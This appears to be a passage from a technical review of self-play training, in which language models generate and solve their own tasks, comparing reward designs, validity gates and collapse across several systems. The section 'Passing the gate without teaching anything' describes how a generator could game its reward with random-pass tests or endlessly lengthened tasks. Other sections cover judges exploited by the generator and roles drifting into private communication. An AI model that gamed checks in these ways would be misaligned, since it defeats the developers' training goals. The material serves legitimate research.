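| 1[p̂ > 0](1 − p̂), or the Self-play SWE-RL reward | 0.26 | 9% |
| p̂(1 − p̂) | 0.5 | 0.4% |

A gated 1 − p̂ reward favors tasks with a true solve rate above 1/K, even though the reward is highest when exactly one of K attempts succeeds. Two successes still earn most of the maximum reward, while zero successes earn the minimum, so the generator does better by keeping the solve rate further from zero. The exactly-one rule removes this incentive by giving two successes the same reward as none, so it favors a solve rate of 1/K.

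The low target also hurts the solver, which learns only from groups that mix successes and failures. With eight attempts, 99% of groups are mixed at p = 0.5, 91% at 0.26 and 66% at 0.125. The gated 1 − p̂ therefore gets considerably harder tasks than p̂(1 − p̂) while leaving few groups that the solver can't learn from, whereas the exactly-one rule leaves about a third.

Developers can also set the target difficulty directly. Wei and colleagues point out that a reward of p̂^a(1 − p̂)^b has its best target near a solve rate of a/(a + b), and the target gets closer to that value as K grows. With a = 1 and b = 3, the generator would aim for a solve rate of roughly a quarter, and the number of attempts would change this only slightly. The band in Tool-R0 puts the target close to 0.5. Acikgoz and colleagues made the band wide because eight attempts give a noisy estimate, and a task of the right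 difficulty shouldn't lose reward through bad luck.

### Large gains, but little from the solve rate

After 150 training steps, the full Self-play SWE-RL method had raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. These gains are well above the noise in the Verified scores, which is about two points. Throughout training, the model also scored higher than one that practised in the same repositories on issues and tests prepared by people. It had practised without any written issue descriptions, although both benchmarks use them.

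Liang and colleagues got a smaller gain in a smaller replication, using their own implementation and starting from 101 software issues. Their model's SWE-bench Pro score rose from 27.7% to 29.1% over two rounds, about as much as scores varied between evaluation runs. The two experiments used different models, data and amounts of training, so their results don't contradict each other, but the large gains may depend on the larger scale of Wei and colleagues' experiment.

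The most interesting result for reward design comes from an ablation in which Wei and colleagues ignored the solver's results when rewarding the generator. The generator received +1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for any that didn't. On the two benchmarks combined, the full reward had only a slight, "largely negligible" advantage over this simpler one.

Their hypothesized explanation is that the solve rate is a weak and noisy signal. The generator can learn little from one number about what made a bug hard. With eight attempts, a wide range of true solve rates also earns nearly the same expected reward, as the flat peak above shows. For the solver, bugs that are too easy or too hard waste effort but do no harm, and collections of real issues contain plenty of both. Even without feedback from the solver, the generator keeps changing, because both roles share one set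 of weights and training on repairs changes how the model writes bugs.

The ablation removed the success gate and the difficulty reward together, so it doesn't show that success gates are useless. A generator that isn't rewarded for difficulty has no incentive to write bugs the solver can't fix, so the gate has nothing to prevent. The informative comparison would keep 1 − p̂ and remove only the gate. Even that might understate the gate's value in other settings, because the consistency checks here already guarantee that a repair exists.

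The instructions to the generator mattered more than the solve rate. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the generator tended to make one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and the solver learned least from these. Telling the generator to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing that prompt with one that asked it to undo past changes from the project's history worked best. The one-line bugs persisted even though the generator received a penalty of 0.8 for any bug that the solver repaired every time. This is consistent with the solve rate being too weak a signal to change the generator's behavior within 150 steps.

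Absolute Zero offers similar evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only as a solver, not as a generator, the average score fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. They suspect that the two roles interfere with each other when one model learns both.

The difficulty reward made more difference in Tool-R0. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 47.84% to 43.54%, and freezing the generator lowered it to 41.65%. The reward may matter more there because the validity checks are much weaker. They confirm that the call labelled correct uses an available tool, includes the required parameters and takes its values from the request, but not that it is the right response to the request. A solver that independently arrives at the same call adds evidence that it is, whereas in Self-play SWE-RL running the tests has already established correctness. Tool-R0 also gives the generator and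 the solver separate weights, and making them share weights lowered accuracy by 17.42 points, so the interference that Zhao and colleagues suspected may be hiding some of the benefit of generator training in the other two systems.

The shape of the reward also seems to matter. When Acikgoz and colleagues kept the band but replaced its smooth edges with a sudden drop to 0, accuracy was 44.10%, barely better than with no difficulty reward. A task just outside a sharp band earns the same reward as one far outside it, so the generator gets no signal for moving toward the band.

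### Passing the gate without teaching anything

More self-play keeps making both sides stronger in games such as chess and Go, but Wei and colleagues argue that this fails when one side sets the tasks. The solver's reward is highest when it always succeeds, while the generator's reward peaks when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. If the generator can hold the solver at that rate permanently, the generator keeps earning its maximum reward and the solver stops learning.

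The most direct way is a test that draws a random number and passes 26% of the time, whatever the code does. Over eight attempts, the solver usually gets a few successes and several failures. The task then passes the success gate with a measured difficulty close to ideal, even though nothing the solver learns can change its pass rate.

Obvious countermeasures don't close this loophole:

- Developers could require a test to give the same result every time it runs on the same code. The generator can then compute the random number from the text of the code. Each repair gets a consistent result, but different repairs still pass or fail arbitrarily.
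- They could require the original code to pass. The generator can add a special case that recognizes the original.
- They could forbid any changes to the tests. The generator can put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

Self-play SWE-RL is exposed to this because its generator writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, although the test files come from the original repository. In Absolute Zero, the generator writes no tests. Absolute Zero also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. This catches programs whose output varies often, but one whose output varies only rarely would usually get through.

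In the other strategy, the generator can pick one narrow skill and keep making the tasks longer, without trickery or new kinds of task. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication. However good the solver becomes, some number of digits will bring its success rate back down to the target. Chaining steps works similarly. If the solver completes a certain kind of step 80% of the time, a task with six such steps has a solve rate of 0.8^6, or about 0.26. Once the solver improves to 90% per step, thirteen steps bring the rate back to about 0.25.

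Every task in such a chain is valid, and the solver completes some of them, so neither a verifier gate nor a success gate would reject the chain. Similarly, Alice, the task-setter in the 2017 experiments, mostly taught the simulated worm to move in one direction. In later work on a system called Self-Guided Self-Play, the language-model tasks that passed the gate also became less varied.

Wei and colleagues present both strategies as theoretical. They think even a very capable generator might not find the random test if it didn't understand its situation. Lengthening tasks that use a single skill seems the greater practical risk, because a generator can learn to do it gradually. Adding a digit or a step to a task that has become too easy raises the reward immediately, while a partly built random-test scheme earns no reward.

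### Keeping the generator from playing too well

The remedies that Wei and colleagues propose follow from an unusual conclusion, which is that the generator shouldn't get too good at maximizing its reward. A generator that has learned to pass the consistency checks and to judge difficulty roughly is useful. One that has fully worked out the rules isn't. They make three recommendations:

- Base the tasks on large and varied real data, such as all available code repositories.
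- Keep the generator close to the behaviour that its instructions originally produced, and stop before it settles into a single narrow skill.
- Don't try to improve a model's use of ordinary language through self-play unless current human language remains part of the training. Two roles that only need to understand each other can drift into a private way of communicating.

The reward does not enforce the second recommendation. A KL penalty is the usual way to enforce it, but Shi and colleagues trained MORE without one.

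The first recommendation has some experimental support from a similar system. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to break and repair short programs. The generator's reward was −1 for an invalid bug, −α for a bug that the solver repaired in all or none of four attempts, and 1 for a bug whose solve rate fell within a chosen band. By the system's own measures, training went as intended. The generator's bugs became harder for a fixed solver, and the solver got better at repairing bugs from a fixed generator.

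Meanwhile, the solver was getting worse at repairing realistic bugs. Choi and colleagues tested it on 127 programming tasks, each with bugs from four sources: people, people editing a language model's code, and two language models that had tried to solve the task and failed. Its repair rate rose early in training and then declined, most sharply on the bugs that people had written or edited. The generator had drifted towards edits that didn't resemble ordinary mistakes, which unit tests and a success gate can't detect because the edits still broke tests and had a suitable solve rate.

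They then anchored the training to 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source. The generator earned a bonus when its edits resembled the reference bugs more than its recent output did, and the solver practised on some of the reference bugs directly. The average repair rate was 7.0 points higher than with ordinary self-play, with gains of 11 points on the language models' bugs and 3.4 on those involving people. This setting was favourable because the reference bugs came from the sources used in the test. But practice on them doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the anchored system also did better than a solver trained on the same reference bugs with a frozen generator.

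## VHG: checking validity separately from solver success

When a generator plants a bug in working code, we know a repair exists because the original code passes the tests. A math question written in English has no such original, so its correct answer must be established some other way before a solve rate can be measured. R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models, both from 2025, use the solver's most common answer. In May 2026, Lai and colleagues published an alternative, verifier-backed hard problem generation (VHG). Its generator writes a solution along with each task, and a separate verifier checks the task and solution together.

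### The solver's vote as the answer key

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start a generator and a solver from the same base model and train them in turn, without any outside questions or answers:

1. The generator writes questions, and a frozen copy of the solver answers each one ten times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label, and p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match it.
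3. The generator receives 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, minus a penalty that grows with the share of similarly worded questions in the batch. A negative total counts as 0.
4. The trained generator writes 8,000 new questions. The solver trains on those where between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and it earns 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

The prompt also asks the generator for a final answer, but neither reward uses it.

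Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, use the same kind of vote for arithmetic and algebra, with four attempts per question. Their generator receives a reward of 1 unless the answers are all the same or all different. They decided against using the generator's own solution as the answer key because both roles run on the same weights, and they saw no reason to trust the generator's answer more than the solver's.

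The exception is programming, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. There the generator writes five unit tests and receives a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some of them but not all. This rewards bad tests, because if the generator gets one of the five expected outputs wrong, a correct program passes only the other four and the generator receives the full reward.

Consensus labels help for a while. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average math score from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but a fourth round lowered it to 46.5. Chen and colleagues' method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79% to 95%.

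### Agreement without correctness

A vote can produce a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues print the sample question 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which the solver answered as 235 because it cut 3.69 down to 3. The right answer is about 235.69. If most attempts make the same slip, 235 becomes the label and the attempts that keep the fraction receive no reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the popular mistake more likely, which increases its share of the next vote.

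Voting also fails on valid questions that are too hard for the solver. If none of the ten attempts is correct, R-Zero discards the question, unless enough of the wrong answers agree, in which case the solver trains on a wrong label.

The questions in this table are invented. The R-Zero rewards leave out the repetition penalty, and the VHG rewards assume a verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Question | Ten answers | Agreement | R-Zero reward | True solve rate | VHG reward |
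|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, easy | 10 right | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sound, moderately hard | 5 right, 5 scattered | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sound, invites a common mistake | 3 right, 5 with the same mistake, 2 scattered | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sound, too hard | 10 different wrong answers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 5 for each of two readings | 0.5 | 1 | None | 0 |

Three of these questions earn the maximum from R-Zero, but only the moderately hard one gets a correct label.

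*Tempo-Zero* (2026) measured how often majority votes fail in a system that poses questions about videos and finds the correct answers by running code. Across 7,420 groups of eight attempts, a majority vote would have picked the wrong label in 52.5%. In 26.3% of the groups, at least one attempt was correct but was outvoted. In 14.8%, all eight attempts agreed on a wrong answer, so even a filter requiring unanimity would have accepted the question.

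In R-Zero, the labels get worse as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues compared the labels with GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions from each round, and the share that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. With Gemini as the judge, it fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds. The decline happened even though both R-Zero models trained under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

Wrong labels do less damage to the solver than you might expect from these figures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a case where only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were correct. Most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label, so they correctly earned nothing. R-Zero's filter weakens this protection because it keeps a question only if at least three of the ten answers agree. When the label on such a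 question is wrong, roughly 30% or more of the solver's attempts earn a reward for a wrong answer. The generator has no such protection, since its reward depends on the agreement itself.

Bad labels probably aren't the only reason R-Zero declines. The 0.6-billion-parameter version began to get worse when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter version kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model also loses variety, or amplifies its biases, when it trains only on its own output.

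### Checking an integral by differentiating the answer

VHG replaces the vote with a verifier gate and has no success gate, so the generator receives

R = V · (1 − p̂)

where V is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, and p̂ comes from ten solver attempts.

The main experiment uses indefinite integrals, where the task is to find a function F whose derivative is a given function f. Differentiation follows fixed rules and integration often doesn't, so it is easy to get from F to f and hard to get back. Each task starts from a seed function. One task in the paper has the seed −1/x, and it works out as follows:

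1. Multiplying the seed by sin(ln|x|) gives F(x) = −sin(ln|x|)/x.
2. The product rule gives the derivative of F. Differentiating −1/x contributes sin(ln|x|)/x², and differentiating the sine contributes −cos(ln|x|)/x².
3. The generator submits f(x) = (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x² as the task and F as the reference solution.
4. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, differentiates F and accepts the pair if the result equals f.
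5. The solver sees only f and tries ten times to find an antiderivative. If it succeeds twice, the generator receives 0.8.

The verifier checks the question and its answer as a pair. If the generator makes a sign error in the second step and submits (sin(ln|x|) + cos(ln|x|))/x² as the integrand, the integral still has an answer, −cos(ln|x|)/x. But the integrand isn't the derivative of F, so SymPy rejects the pair and the generator gets no reward. The validity rates that Lai and colleagues report for integrals are therefore a lower bound on the share of questions that had an answer.

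For integrals, a program checks the generator's solution, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This answers Chen and colleagues' objection to using that solution. The generator also has an advantage over the solver here, since it can choose the answer before it writes the question.

### Rewarding tasks that the solver always fails

A success gate relies on a successful attempt to show that a task has an answer. VHG establishes this before the solver starts. If the solver then fails all ten attempts at an integral, the integral is still valid but hard for this solver, and the generator receives the full reward of 1. The expected reward for a valid task is exactly 1 − p, where p is the solver's probability of success, so unlike in Self-play SWE-RL, the number of attempts doesn't set a target difficulty.

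The solver can't learn from an integral that it always fails to solve, so Lai and colleagues train it only on tasks with a measured solve rate between 0.1 and 0.9. They keep the other verified tasks in an archive and have each new solver attempt them again. An integral that the first solver couldn't solve can enter training once a later solver gets it right.

Valid tasks that the solver always failed never made up more than 9% of the pool, so most of the generator's reward still came from integrals that the solver sometimes got right.

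Lai and colleagues tested larger models on a set of integrals from the hardest end of the pool. A model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 47% of single attempts and solved 86% of the integrals at least once in eight attempts. SymPy had checked the reference answers, so the other 14% were valid but hard. The generator that wrote the integrals has only 4 billion parameters.

### Validity improved first, then difficulty

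Over 200 steps of the first iteration, the generator learned the two parts of its reward one after the other. The last column is the share of valid pairs multiplied by the solver's average failure rate on them.

| Training step | Valid pairs | Solve rate on valid pairs | Implied average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% | 0.38 |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% | 0.62 |

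For the first 50 steps, the valid integrals got slightly easier. The reward formula suggests this happened because improving validity could initially raise the reward more than increasing difficulty could. At the start, making every pair valid would have multiplied the average reward by 3.3, while making every valid task unsolvable for the solver would have multiplied it by only 1.6. By step 50 these factors were 1.5 and 1.7, so there was more to gain from difficulty. Pairs that were valid and hard, with a solve rate of at most 30%, then rose from 27.5% of the output to 58.5%.

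A quarter of the output was still invalid at the end. The gate gives the generator no reward for an invalid pair, but it can't stop a small model from making algebra mistakes, and harder integrals leave more room for them. In the pools from both VHG and R-Zero, the valid share fell almost steadily as the measured difficulty rose. The generator is meant to produce problems with low solve rates, but these are also more likely to be invalid, which is a good reason to check validity before measuring difficulty.

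Over three iterations, the VHG solver's success rate on single attempts rose from 28.8% to 51.0% on competition problems from AntiderivBench, a benchmark that draws on MIT's annual Integration Bee. R-Zero reached only 30.5% after three iterations. The VHG solver also improved on tasks unrelated to integrals, such as a set of Python exercises where its score rose from 62.4% to 68.2%.

Much of the improvement on integrals doesn't require a generator. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing problems reached 38.8% on the competition set, compared with 45.4% after VHG's first iteration. R-Zero did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, so its self-written questions were less useful than existing problems for training on integrals.

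Lai and colleagues compared VHG and R-Zero as whole systems. VHG starts from seed functions and fine-tunes its generator on examples that a stronger model wrote, while R-Zero starts without either. They also ran each later iteration once and didn't equalize total computation. The results favor verified tasks over voted ones, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from the validity gate.

### When the verifier is a language model

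Lai and colleagues write that their gate makes it "impossible" for the generator to benefit from invalid problems. With an exact checker, this is close to true. When they rechecked 4,076 pairs that the integral verifier had accepted, two failed. The generator can still repeat itself, because the verifier doesn't compare tasks with each other. In one sample from the first iteration, 249 valid outputs contained 102 different integrals.

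Most mathematics has no equivalent of differentiating the answer. For general math questions, Lai and colleagues first apply fixed rules that reject malformed output, near-copies of the seed question and degenerate answers. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, then answers five yes-or-no questions:

- Is the problem well posed?
- Is the solution correct?
- Does the final answer cover everything the problem asks for?
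- Is the problem still recognizably related to the seed?
- Is it more than a trivial copy?

All five answers must be yes.

A judge with a low error rate can still misdirect the generator, because the broken tasks it accepts tend to earn the highest rewards. Suppose that three quarters of the generator's pairs are sound, and that the solver never matches the answer for 5% of the sound pairs or for any of the broken ones. If the judge accepts every sound pair and 10% of the broken ones, only about 3% of the accepted pairs are broken, but 40% of the accepted pairs that earn the full reward are broken. Training makes the generator more likely to repeat the pairs it was rewarded for, so the judge's error rate can rise.

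In this example, a success gate would exclude every broken pair, but also the sound pairs that the solver always fails. It would do more harm than good for integrals, because SymPy accepts almost no broken pairs, but it may be worthwhile when a language model is the judge. In the general-math experiment, the solver's training data had this protection, but the generator's reward did not. The data required a solve rate of at least 0.1, which means that at least one attempt in ten had matched the reference answer.

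The available figures don't show how accurate the judge, DeepSeek V3.2, was. A second language model, GPT-5.4, checked the questions intended for the solver and passed 20,670 of 46,080 candidates, about 45%. The rest may have failed because the generator learned to satisfy DeepSeek V3.2 without learning to write sound questions, because GPT-5.4 was stricter, or because the generator made many ordinary mistakes. People would need to read a sample of the verdicts to tell these explanations apart, and Lai and colleagues report no human check of either judge. They acknowledge that the judge can accept subtle errors and underspecified problems, and they claim exact validity only for integrals.

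The judge may also miss the same kinds of errors that the generator makes, because one DeepSeek model wrote the examples from which the generator first learned to pose problems and another DeepSeek model judged the results.

The 32-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the hardest general-math questions at least once in eight attempts. Unlike the unsolved integrals, which had to be hard, some of the remaining 29% could be broken, and the experiment doesn't distinguish broken questions from hard ones.

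General-math training ran for one iteration and raised the average over the benchmark problems from 56.8% to 69.0%. The table shows VHG's lead in percentage points over each alternative after one iteration.

| Alternative | Integrals | General math |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 20.0 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing problems | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| The same, with the generator's starting examples added | 5.9 | 1.5 |
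| R-Zero, best of three iterations | 10.9 | 2.8 |

VHG's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is about a third as large in general math as in integrals. The weaker verifier may be one reason, but the base model also had less to gain in general math from any kind of training. VHG did slightly worse than R-Zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Lai and colleagues attribute this to VHG's focus on harder questions.

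Other evidence suggests that a strict gate is worth using only if the verifier is accurate. In *Checking the Checkers*, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a verifier approved were correct. Giving approved answers more weight in a vote beat ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons, but using the same verdicts to discard answers made the results worse.

Training the judge alongside the other two models could make it less reliable. *Sci-CoE* (2026) explains that when a verifier is rewarded for approving solutions that the consensus supports, its safest way to earn that reward is to check something trivial, such as the format, because nearly every solution passes. Lai and colleagues avoid this by keeping their judge fixed, but a fixed judge can't learn to catch the errors that the generator discovers.

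### Only questions the generator can answer

Requiring a reference solution limits the generator to questions it can solve, because it gets no reward for an excellent question without a correct solution. R-Zero's generator can produce questions it can't solve, but the vote over the solver's answers is then unlikely to label them correctly.

How much of a drawback this is depends on whether the generator can work backwards. For integrals it can, so it can pose problems that it might well fail to solve if it saw only the integrand. But every task it builds this way has a closed-form answer. Integrals with no elementary antiderivative, such as that of e^(−x²), never come up, so the solver gets no practice at recognizing them.

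In general math, the generator usually has to solve its own problem, and its instructions keep the problems modest. It should make a small change to the seed question, preferably adding one inference, and the solution should need no new theorem and fit in eight short sentences. For example, a seed question about the number of divisors of 6! becomes a question about how many divisors of 10! are perfect squares. The judge also rejects any question whose intended answer is that no solution exists, even though some good mathematical questions have that answer.

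A second solver could show that some questions the generator can't answer are solvable, as the antagonist does in PAIRED and the teacher does in SWE-growth. The generator could then pose anything that either model can solve. This would still require a way to check the second solver's answer, because otherwise its success means only that two models agree.

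## Two experiments on gating the training pool and gating the reward

A validity check can withhold the generator's reward for a broken task, which changes what the generator learns to write. It can also act as a data gate, changing what the solver learns by keeping the broken task out of its training pool.

If developers only withhold the reward for invalid tasks, the solver still trains on those tasks, which made up a quarter of VHG's output even after 200 steps. If they only filter invalid tasks out of the training pool, the generator can still earn its highest reward for writing them, so fewer and fewer usable tasks may reach the solver. VHG and many similar systems do both, so their results don't show how much each measure contributes.

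### Switching the data gate on and off

*Survive or Collapse* varies the data gate separately from the rewards. The same 4-billion-parameter model writes a Python function and an input as the generator, and predicts the output as the solver. The gate admits a program to the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every response that the system can parse enters the pool.

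The solver's reward is either 1 for matching Python's output or the share of the group's 16 answers that agree with its own. The generator's reward is always 1 − p̂, where p̂ is measured over eight fresh attempts and scored against either Python's output or the output the generator claimed when it wrote the task.

A parallel experiment replaces Python with a small artificial language of 15 operators, such as ADD, MAX and if-then-else, acting on two whole numbers. Every accepted expression has exactly one output, so no task is ambiguous.

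| Data gate | Answer key for the generator's reward | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Generator's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Generator's claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
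| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Generator's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, all three runs with the data gate improved greatly, and all four runs without it fell almost to zero, whichever rewards they used. The same split appeared on two other tests, one of working out an input from an output and one of writing code.

The paper also tracks the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. In both ungated Python runs with the agreement reward, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so nearly all of the solver's attempts agreed and nearly all were wrong. Training can't escape that state because equal rewards within a group give no learning signal.

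The ungated runs that based the reward on true outputs failed for a different reason. The pool filled with Python programs whose output depends on details such as the arbitrary order of a set or the display of a decimal, so even a correct prediction might not match the answer key. The artificial language rules out such programs, and there the same two configurations stayed near their starting accuracy. The paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate therefore holds for Python, but a reward based on true outputs did prevent collapse where the task language excluded ambiguity. Still, those runs didn't clearly learn anything. With 150 test expressions per run, the standard error is about four points, so the rise to about 0.61 in the gated runs is modest evidence of learning, while the fall to 0.18 is far too large to be noise.

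When the solver earned its reward for agreement and the gate was off, the run that gave the generator the true answer key collapsed into false consensus in fewer steps than the run that used the generator's own claims. The hypothesis is that a generator with the true key writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts converge more easily.

Every run included a KL penalty with β = 0.01, the same value R-Zero used. The penalty didn't prevent any of the four collapses on Python. A larger β might have done better, but the experiments never varied it.

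The experiments also never put a validity gate on the generator's reward. They changed the answer key used to compute 1 − p̂, but no run set the reward to zero for an invalid program while still letting the solver train on it. The results show that a data gate can keep training stable even if the generator's reward has no success gate, but they don't show that a properly gated reward would fail without a data gate.

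### How much leakage the gate can tolerate

*Survive or Collapse* also tested gates that let each failing program through with probability ε. These runs used the agreement reward and the generator's own claims, so neither reward used true outputs. At ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20 but dropped to 0.004 at ε = 0.40. A broader score averaged over several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting value at ε = 0.40, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the collapse.

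Even if the gate admits a fixed fraction ε of the programs that fail the check, the broken share of the pool grows as the generator gets worse. If a fraction f of the generator's programs fail and nothing else filters them, that share is εf/(1 − f + εf). With ε = 0.4, it is 15% when three in ten programs fail and 78% when nine in ten do.

When the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate throughout. This is puzzling because a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. Either a late leak is more damaging, or results vary too much between runs for these comparisons to tell.

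A run can also avoid collapse without continuing to improve. In the fully gated version of these runs, fewer than 1% of the generator's outputs entered the pool late in training. The paper attributes this mainly to a difficulty filter, because letting broken programs through didn't increase the supply of usable tasks until training had already collapsed. A reward of 1 − p̂ may have contributed, since it is highest for tasks that the solver always fails.

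### A gate protects only what it checks

A program that runs and gives the same output twice can still be useless or misleading as training data. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly fine-tuned code models on 5,000 of their own programs per round. They compared no filter, external filters such as compilation and fixed quality rules, and filters that relied on the model's own scores. The external filters kept the code runnable, but every version scored lower on the benchmarks than it had at the start. In the clearest failure, the model's acceptance scores rose while its programs became less correct. The experiment used supervised training on the model's own solutions, with no generator reward, so it doesn't contradict the results for output prediction. But it is a reason not to treat a strict gate as sufficient for every kind of self-training, because a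 program can compile without doing what someone asked for.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) ran a closer test in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, using the same base model and a similar prediction task. They fine-tuned the model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The generator then wrote a one-sentence specification and a program that implemented it, and Python ran the program to produce the answer key. The program contained the misreading, so the key did too, on all 1,302 tasks they audited. After three rounds, the solver still gave the right reading in no more than 3% of its answers. This share rose to between 23% and 58% when a copy of the model without the planted error wrote the program behind the key. Execution worked much better on a false belief about Python itself, because running code shows what it does. The share of answers reflecting a wrong rule for rounding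 halves fell from about 61% to 4%.

The same study shows that a data gate based on solver success can exclude the tasks that could correct a model's error. Training kept only tasks that the solver got right in one to seven of eight attempts. A second planted error made the model count "the k-th smallest" from zero on nearly every attempt. In one run, 395 of 428 such tasks in the first round had the correct key, but the filter admitted only one task because the solver almost never produced the correct answer. After six rounds of training, the error still appeared in 96% of answers, down from 100%.

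### When valid outputs are too rare

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) ran into this shortage at the start of training. It trained one model with 3 billion parameters both to generate formally verified programming tasks and to solve them. As generator, the model writes a specification, which states what a program must guarantee. As solver, it writes the program and the proof hints that Verus, a verification tool for Rust, needs to check it. Verus then accepts or rejects the result.

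This gate is excellent for checking correctness but provides little feedback early in training. If a share v of outputs passes and training compares outputs in groups of N, the whole group fails with probability (1 − v)^N. Every reward in that group is then zero, so the model learns nothing from it. The untrained model solved 0.4% of attempts on Dafny2Verus, a benchmark of 274 verification problems. At that rate, only about 3% of groups of eight would contain any success (1 − 0.996^8 ≈ 0.03). Raising that share to half would take about 173 attempts per group.

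Yang first fine-tunes the model on accepted outputs, which raises v before the main reinforcement learning begins. The last column shows the formula's result for each stage.

| Training so far | Success rate (v) | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 3% |
| 68 starter examples with reasoning from two larger models | about 0.5% | 4% |
| Plus verified outputs from an early reinforcement-learning round | about 2.8% | 20% |
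| All 16,635 accepted examples from earlier rounds | 26.6% | 92% |

The last column is optimistic because it is calculated as if every task had the same success rate. If some tasks are easy and others impossible, more groups of attempts fail completely, even when the average success rate is the same. For example, of 74 problems in another benchmark, MBPP, the finished model solved 30 in all 100 samples and 40 in none, so attempts within a group would differ on only four problems. Its average success rate was 44%, and at that rate the formula would predict a useful signal from nearly every group.

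Yang argues that starvation can make a model worse as well as slow it down. When one output in eight succeeds, training pushes the model away from the seven sampled failures, which are a tiny part of what it could get wrong. The optimizer also keeps a running average of past updates, so it continues moving the model in roughly that direction for about ten steps even if no new signal arrives. Yang presents this mechanism as plausible but not proven. One reason for caution is that long stretches without signal should be uncommon. A full training step includes up to 64 specifications with eight attempts each, and even at v = 0.4%, about 87% of steps of that size would contain at least one success.

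### ANCORA's gates and results

ANCORA builds each new specification by modifying an existing one, called a seed. A new specification joins the seed pool only if it isn't a near-duplicate and the solver has produced at least one verified solution. This data gate controls which tasks can seed later ones. The solver still practises on any specification that passes the initial filter, including ones it fails to solve. By step 1,500 the pool had grown from 436 seeds to 1,258. But in the main run the generator worked from the original seeds, so the additions can hardly explain its results.

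The generator's reward is 1 if exactly one of eight solver attempts succeeds and 0 otherwise. A specification must pass format and content checks to be eligible, but passing them never adds partial credit, a rule Yang calls "gate, do not grade".

With reinforcement learning, the success rate on Dafny2Verus rose from 26.6% to 81.5%. An earlier self-play system whose generator wasn't trained by reinforcement learning had reached 65.6%, and ANCORA scored 74.3% with that system's prompt style. All of these scores come from a setting that uses the benchmark's own specifications as seeds, so they measure how well a model can practise on the problems it will face. When ANCORA trained only from Dafny2Verus seeds, it scored 36.2% on MBPP and 17.2% on HumanEval, compared with 8.8% and 6.2% after fine-tuning alone.

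Two further runs left one role out of the updates. Since both roles share the same weights, training the other role could still change the "frozen" one.

- With the generator frozen, the model nearly kept up at first, scoring 36.9% against 38.6% at step 99. It levelled off by step 300 and was 14.4 points behind at step 499.
- With the solver frozen, the generated tasks became either trivial or unsolvable, and by step 400 the model had fallen below its score after fine-tuning.

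The frozen-solver run shows that a success gate is not always enough to keep tasks solvable. Unsolvable tasks received no reward in that run, but the generator still drifted towards them. Once almost no task was solved exactly once, the reward could no longer steer the generator back towards solvable tasks.

Other runs collapsed even with the gates and the fine-tuning in place. They used p̂(1 − p̂) as the generator's reward and differed in how they chose seeds. When they chose seeds by recent average reward, the share of valid specifications fell below 10% by about step 570 in both runs. Most rejected specifications lacked the required clause stating what the program must guarantee. When they chose seeds by best past result, 77% of specifications were still valid at step 528, but the generator's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, had fallen from 1.13 to 0.046.

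A milder form of this affected the main run. Generator entropy fell from 1.443 at the start to 0.947 by step 528, 0.486 by step 1,999, and 0.232 about 250 steps later. If these are per-token averages in natural units, as is usual, the generator went from the equivalent of about four equally likely choices per token to little more than one. It kept producing valid specifications throughout. Yang suggests that the loss of variety may have contributed to the late plateau in scores, but the run doesn't establish that.

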